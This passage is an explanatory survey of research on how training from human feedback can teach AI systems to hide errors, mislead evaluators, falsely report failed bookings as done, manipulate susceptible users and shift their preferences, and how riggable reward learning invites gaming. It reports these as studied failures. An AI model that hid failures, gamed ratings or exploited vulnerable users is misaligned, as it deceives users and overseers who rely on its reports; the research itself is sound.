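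$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o}(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

which measures how good the behaviour looks. Training then favours the policy that looks best on average.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. The attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, which adds 10 points, and a 50% chance of failing, which subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and the user considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one. A success appears in the log either way, but after a hidden failure the log ends with the driver, as if the assistant had stopped there. If the user considers those two explanations equally likely, they value such a log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure.

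| | True value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Second installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the log hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| Average when the assistant shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average when the assistant hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though this makes the user worse off. Showing errors would look better to the user only if they were more than 83% sure that something had failed when the log showed no errors.

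Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the policy looks better to people than the best policy would, and if people overestimate its results by more, on average, than they would overestimate the best policy's. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should stop after the driver. That is worth 1, but to a user who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, it looks like −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. Making users more suspicious can thus replace one failure with the other. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best policy doesn't look best,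 any worse policy that does must show at least one of the two failures. (The proof assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation.)

The problem would disappear if the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved. A user who knew that the assistant always suppressed errors would interpret every log without errors as a failure. But users can't know exactly how a product behaves when it changes every few hours.

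### What a model of the user's beliefs can restore

A learner could instead account for the user's limited view by looking for rewards that explain the user's choices given what the user believed at the time. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of those beliefs, it can't always find the true rewards. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the user's choices. If the user considers them equally likely, true rewards of 10 for each would produce the same choices as 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors suppressed. A learner that chose the second pair would still teach the assistant to suppress errors.

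In general, let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the user's beliefs, and let $G'$ be any change in total rewards that could result from changing the rewards of individual situations. The feedback determines the true totals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, exactly when

$$\mathbf{B}G' = 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad G' = 0$$

If some other $G'$ satisfies the equation, adding it to the true rewards leaves the user's feedback unchanged but may change which policy is best.

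The condition can hold even when the user can't tell two events apart. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so success looks the same as not trying. The situations in "not trying" also occur in other sequences that the user can identify. Feedback on those sequences determines the value of not trying, and the value of success then follows from the average of the two.

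Lang and colleagues tested both approaches in four small cases with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary learning chose the wrong policy every time, while learning that accounted for the beliefs found the best policy in three cases. In the fourth, it chose a policy that still hid errors, because the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. They prove that when the feedback is unambiguous, small mistakes about the user's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the rewards. But a company would have to estimate those beliefs for many different people, and people don't form a belief about every detail of a complex system. It may be easier to show users more, as OpenAI did with the white lines, or to pay for a full check of a small sample.

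### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

People can also miss errors because they don't have time to check everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether training on human ratings makes this worse. They trained small, now outdated language models on two tasks. The first was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the second was to solve a programming problem.

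For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly wrote two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

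| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. Evaluators put as much effort into checking the trained model's work, using the full three minutes on answers from both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When arguing for a wrong answer, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those. One such program passed only 26.8%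 of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code truncated each passage, removing the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify a correct answer, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

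Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors were more convincing. They also didn't retrain on the programming task, where the code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if those cuts explained most of the effect there.

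In a reply included in the LessWrong forum version of the critique, the original team defends the setup as realistic because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. That describes many users fairly, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model. The experiment is better evidence about training where neither the model nor the judge can find the right answer than about training on human ratings in general.

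### Polite users and nightly training

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies what happens when a model learns repeatedly from user reactions. It reports 127 simulated runs, most lasting between 14 days and a year, with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights to make the model more likely to repeat those attempts.

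Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 test tasks. The score started at about 13, mainly because the model usually ran out of steps before buying anything. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Letting the model also read the user's reaction didn't prevent the decline. In five runs of this kind that each lasted a year, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

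Kongsilp therefore added a separate model that only classified users' reactions and never changed during a run. The first version worked fairly well with a user who reacted plainly to the outcome. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, although each run had learned from at most seven attempts.

The second version faced a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely. In one case, the user wanted a pair of loafers and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The classifier gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the model was trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

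The third version scored a reaction only if it gave a clear verdict on the result, which excluded sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59% instead of 70%). The comparison isn't fully independent, because the instructions for labelling the third version's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. A larger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the data mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them.

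With the third version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by runs judged on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one attempt on the first night in which the user politely gave up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with more than 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but the first version's runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests limiting the judge that knows the outcome to two lessons a day, which would test this explanation directly.

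### Sincere thanks for hidden failures

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer said that was all they needed. The classifier gave the conversation the top score with 99% confidence.

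The classifier had understood the customer correctly. Even so, 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Before any learning, it had accepted only 6% of successful airline conversations but 30% of failed ones. This may be partly because some airline requests break the rules and the right response is to refuse them, which gives the customer little reason for thanks. (An agent can also create a false impression itself, for example by confirming a booking it never made.)

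After 30 days of learning from users' reactions in these conversations, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. When it learned from true outcomes instead, the rate rose from 28% to 35%. The results for all tasks together are less clear. The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from reactions, and to 13% when it learned only from real successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The smaller model ended slightly higher with reactions (15%) than with true outcomes (13%).

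Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 among the 72 runs whose judge didn't know the true outcome. The relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a classifier, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

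All of these users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop user's habits, including how often it gave up politely. Real users may be more or less polite. The models were also tiny by current standards, and in WebShop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. A company that pools reactions from millions of people is unlikely to ruin its model with one mistaken lesson, but pooling wouldn't remove an error that most users share, such as thanking an agent for a cancellation that never happened. Kongsilp recommends learning from a verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Some hidden failures become apparent later, when a customer returns an item or finds that a flight is still booked, so a company could wait for the outcome before asking for feedback.

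## When the system can change the people who rate it

Waiting for the outcome before asking for feedback assumes that the person still judges by their own standards when they answer. A system that someone talks to every day can affect those standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. Later she asks for fast food anyway. If training has taught the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. She would then sincerely give it top ratings, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

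### Ratings from a changing person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action in a given situation never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace that single reward with a separate one for each state of mind the person might be in. They write the state of mind as $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates things. The reward for a step is then $R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the system's action affects the person's next state of mind as well as the next situation:

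$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The model assumes the designer knows how the person would rate everything in every state of mind, so the problems that follow don't come from poor measurement.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially rates such content −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. Doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. Over three steps, a system that always shows the content collects −100, +100 and +100, a total of 100, while a system that does nothing collects 0. A system that learns from the ratings Bob gives at each step therefore does best by converting him. With two steps the choices tie, and with more than three the advantage grows. If the steps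 continue forever, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing at any discount factor above 0.5.

The answer depends on which Bob does the rating.

| Whose ratings count | Three steps of conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks mostly use the first kind of rating, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify comparing ratings from two different states of mind on the same scale. A defense of these systems that says the converted Bob comes out ahead because he enjoys the content depends on that comparison. If the original Bob knew how the ratings were summed, he could rate the first exposure −1,000 to stop the system from converting him. The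 converted Bob could then raise his ratings to cancel that out, and so on without limit.

Letting the final Bob decide is worse, because the system is then rewarded for converting him even if there is only one step. He looks back on the conversion as a conspiracy theorist and approves. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Anything in the reply that wins the reader over, including flattery, then counts in its favour.

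Letting the initial Bob decide protects him in this example, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and convert him back if he lost interest. Collecting new ratings from time to time might not help, because a person the system has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay there.

A person can even ask for a change that they later regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes urges him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

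### Five other definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. Besides the present, final and initial self, they consider these five.

| Definition | What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Ratings by the person the user would have become without the system | It gives no credit for helping someone develop further, and it still pushes the reluctant poet to write |
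| Constrained present self | Ratings at the time, using only behaviour that leaves the user's development unchanged | Often nothing is allowed except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The next rating only | It still chooses clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged self | Ratings by the one self that the designers consider right | The designers have to pick that self, and following its wishes can still change the person |
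| Unambiguous improvement | Outcomes that every possible self rates at least as highly as having no system | Often nothing passes except doing nothing |

The last definition is their own proposal. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{doing nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This rule allows some influence. For example, a language course could qualify if both the beginner and the fluent speaker they become are glad of it. But any self that objects can block a policy, so the system could never help someone give up a habit that their present self wants to keep.

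Each of the eight definitions either leads to influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it is useless in many cases. The evidence is a handful of very small examples, which are enough to show that none of the definitions is safe everywhere, but not that each would fail in a particular product or that nobody could find a better one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

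### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. Researchers had disagreed about whether shortening the horizon reduces the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change somebody's mind, training that counts rewards only five conversations ahead can't teach the system that doing so increases reward.

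Second, a longer horizon gives the system more time to recover the reward it gives up to influence a user. Suppose changing a user lowers reward by 100 points at the start and raises every later rating by 1 point. The change reduces total reward over 50 steps but increases it after 100, which a daily user reaches in a little over three months. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

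The third effect works in the opposite direction, because influence can also have costs that arrive late. Suppose a user rates ordinary news 2 and clickbait 3, but after one piece of clickbait they lose trust and rate everything 1. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns at most 5 and news earns 6, so a system that looks further ahead holds back. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. (A system that knows when the session will end does better still by saving the clickbait for the last item, which brings the total to 7.)

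These effects can combine so that influencing the person is the better choice only at intermediate planning horizons. In one of the paper's examples, the system must commit at the first step to either influencing the person or doing nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence gives the higher total only if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so a company that tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

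### Simulated recommendations

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) illustrate the second effect with an earlier simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers trained one policy to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement over the whole series of recommendations. They then scored the users' choices against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

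| Tastes used for scoring | Next-item policy | Long-run policy | Long-run policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run policy had the highest engagement, the only one of the three measures that a company would normally see. It achieved this by moving nearly everyone's tastes to the same small region, and the value people received, judged by their original tastes, was slightly below zero. The next-item policy moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. The version with a penalty for shifting tastes had somewhat lower engagement but did much better on the other two measures, which is unsurprising because its training rewarded them directly.

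The researchers designed the simulation so that this could happen. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy, so the long-run policy could satisfy users better by giving them those tastes. The results show that a standard training method will produce a policy that exploits such an opportunity without any instruction to do so, but not how often real recommenders have one.

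The researchers could read users' tastes directly from the simulation, but a company can't, so they also trained a model to estimate tastes from logged choices. Its estimates were too favourable to the long-run policy, giving it a score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes when the true score was −0.08. But the model correctly ranked the long-run policies with and without the penalty, which would be enough to warn a company before a release.

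### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up from susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns from users who will reward harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

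They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, where the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
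| Advice | Uncertainty about whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication | To play down the risks so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan "a clever one" and added advice on keeping colleagues from noticing. Models from the Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

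The booking and politics results extend two problems found in ordinary feedback: failures that users can't see, and flattery. The advice setting adds a new problem, because the chatbot's reply changes what the user does next, which affects the rating. In the simulation, users who took the risky action had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so persuading them raised the chatbot's ratings.

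Even so, the simulated users mostly had their weaknesses from the start. Williams and colleagues call the chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming", to distinguish it from tampering that changes what people want more deeply and lastingly. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where slower influence might have worked, but training was unstable and the chatbot became no more harmful than with one or two turns. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit susceptible people, but much weaker evidence that it would learn to change what people want.

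### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Many real people who confide in a chatbot would give it a low rating for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds suggesting that they were independent, and they didn't reward harmful replies. The rest had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement as before. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

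A small minority of susceptible users can be enough to train a chatbot to give harmful replies if it can identify them, even imperfectly. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, a harmful reply loses 0.96 points on average, and training eliminates it. But suppose some phrase appears in every susceptible user's message and in 1% of other people's. Two thirds of the users who write it are then susceptible, so a harmful reply to that phrase gains about 0.34 points on average. Training then rewards the chatbot for giving harmful replies to the phrase, and about one in three of the people it harms are not susceptible.

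The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another version, the opening situations were identical and the chatbot could learn about the user only from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing personal profiles from the chatbot's memory would therefore not reliably protect users.

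For comparison, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. That is well below 2%, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward harmful replies. But Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the susceptible share shrank, and a popular chatbot has so many conversations that one in 300 is still a very large number.

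### Why safety data, filters and standard tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot was nearly as harmful as without them, probably because the examples didn't resemble the conversations in which users rated harmful replies highly.

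The second was to have GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users rated these conversations highly and the filter didn't remove them, even though the filter's instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking errors.

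In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. In the advice setting, as in booking, the filter missed much of the subtler persuasion. Training with a filter also rewards the chatbot for getting past it.

Standard tests barely detected the change. One was a well-known test for toxic language, and two were tests for sycophancy, in which a user hints at an answer or expresses an opinion about a poem or argument. Scores often stayed about the same after training. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, they did not change at all, because nothing in the tests resembled the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data to training improved the scores but left the therapy chatbot harmful, so a company that relied on such tests would have been falsely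 reassured.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't have been conclusive either. When the researchers let the trained therapy model reason privately before replying, the reasoning almost never led it to drop harmful advice. It usually justified encouraging the user as good for the user's well-being. The model hadn't been trained with this reasoning, so it was apparently justifying behaviour it had already learned. Checking replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training worked better where the harm was obvious, but only the developer has those conversations.

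### Simulated users and newer evidence

An obvious objection is that no real people took part. The same kind of language model that learned to please the users also simulated most of them. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took up a risky habit always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not measure how often it does, and that the 2% result means only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones for it to emerge. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

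They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators, but that support is weaker because Chandna and colleagues later found a flaw in the training code. The 2% argument also has a gap, because the simulated susceptible users rewarded harm consistently and their messages revealed their susceptibility. Real ratings are sparse and noisy, so the same pattern would be harder to learn, though a company with millions of users has far more data.

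Later research has tested parts of the argument on real people and newer models. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models acting as customer advisers. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without hidden instructions, then gave it hidden instructions to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without hidden instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it did so and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

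Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying money was no issue. The rate was 6.7 points higher for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less pressure than knowledgeable ones.

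The study shows that many recent models can already recognise a vulnerable person and adapt how they persuade that person. Training on ratings would only have to make models use this ability more often, as it does with agreement and flattery. The study doesn't replicate Williams and colleagues' experiment, because its models didn't learn their goals from feedback.

It also matters whether people would notice the system influencing them, because they could then rate it down. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen that option, this increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. Yet people still rated the adviser as helpful. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues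 (2026) found that manipulative wording changed how far 120 participants trusted and complied with a model.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as likely to distort users' view of reality, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Some users later cut off relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. But Claude was mostly confirming suspicions users already had, so it would be misleading to say it was steering passive people towards views that earn it better ratings.

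### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

Influence can be good. People go to teachers, therapists and personal trainers to change, and they may resent the process at the time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman named Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired, but the nudge gives her energy, and then she approves of it. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, although some would find it paternalistic.

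Diana's case and Bob's are mathematically identical, with the same number of states of mind and the same choices, transitions and ratings. Any rule that uses only those quantities must treat the two cases alike, so it will either convert Bob or leave Diana on the sofa. The cases differ in facts that the ratings don't contain, such as whether the content is true and whether the person has good reasons for their new view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this work that alignment remains undefined until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences count.

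Researchers have proposed ways to distinguish harmful influence from acceptable influence. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, a change in behaviour isn't a harm in itself if it fits the person's own values, but a single conversation often doesn't reveal those values. Jiang and colleagues use a narrower test that requires only the text. They count persuasion as exploitation when the adviser uses the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure to accept an option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. They don't count sympathy or an honest account of the costs.

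Even this narrow test is hard to apply. Two people who labelled 300 replies agreed well on whether the adviser was promoting an option (Cohen's kappa of 0.90) but less well on whether it was exploiting the customer (0.69). Language models without special training for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy at recognising exploitation, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled replies reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training examples.

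## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing feedback

Since manipulation is hard to detect, some researchers have tried to change training so that a system gains nothing by influencing its feedback. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain why ordinary training can reward such influence in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. Each answer the agent gets changes what it aims for, and therefore how much reward it can expect. If some goals are easier to achieve than others, the agent can gain by steering people towards an easy one or by choosing whom to ask.

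### Riggable and influenceable learning

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes the child's goal. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine, because rewards are easier to get in banking. Whether asking a parent teaches the child anything depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Either parent's answer then reveals something that was true before the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. It fits the formula

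$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $R$ is a possible goal, $\mu$ is a possible state of the world and $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about the world, but the world alone determines which goal is right.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and does best by asking the mother. This process is riggable, meaning the agent's behaviour changes the goal it can expect to end up with.

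A riggable agent may accept a loss that no goal justifies. If asking the mother loses 1 point whatever the goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point the child would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either goal, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

A third possibility is that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent doesn't change the expected goal. But the process is still influenceable, because if the parents happen to disagree, the child's "correct" career depends on whom they asked and wasn't settled beforehand.

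An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so swapping doesn't change the expected goal. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps and then plays to lose.

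An assistant that decides when to ask for a rating can influence the rating it gets. In Coroiu and colleagues' experiment, people gave mostly positive answers when asked just after the robot had delivered a crate. A system that learned to ask only at such moments would get better ratings without doing its job any better.

### Counterfactual reward learning

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write an easy goal and put it inside. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have put there had they never switched the agent on, writing its own goal doesn't help, because that goal isn't evidence of what they would have written.

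To apply this to any learning process, a designer chooses a default way of behaving, $\pi_0$. The agent then pursues the goal it would have learned by following that default:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

If the default is to ask the mother, the right career is whichever one she would name. The child can still ask the father, but his answer is only a clue to what the mother would say.

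Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and both parents. The father was one square away and the mother was two squares away. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the money if the goal was banking, or 1 point for reaching the stethoscope if the goal was medicine, and lost 0.1 points for each move. An agent that had asked neither parent treated the two goals as equally likely. The scores below are calculated with the mother's answer taken as correct.

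| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (agent knows) | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (agent knows) | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
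| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The counterfactual agent leads partly because its goal is defined as the mother's answer. The ordinary agent's behaviour is more informative, especially in the second row. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, it gives itself half credit for the money. A deployed assistant with this flaw might never ask users whether they want fewer notifications.

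The remedy requires a lot of work before the agent starts. Designers have to choose the default and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy them in unintended ways. The agent also has to work out what people would have said in a situation that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for live feedback, because one of its main attractions is that people can correct a system during use.

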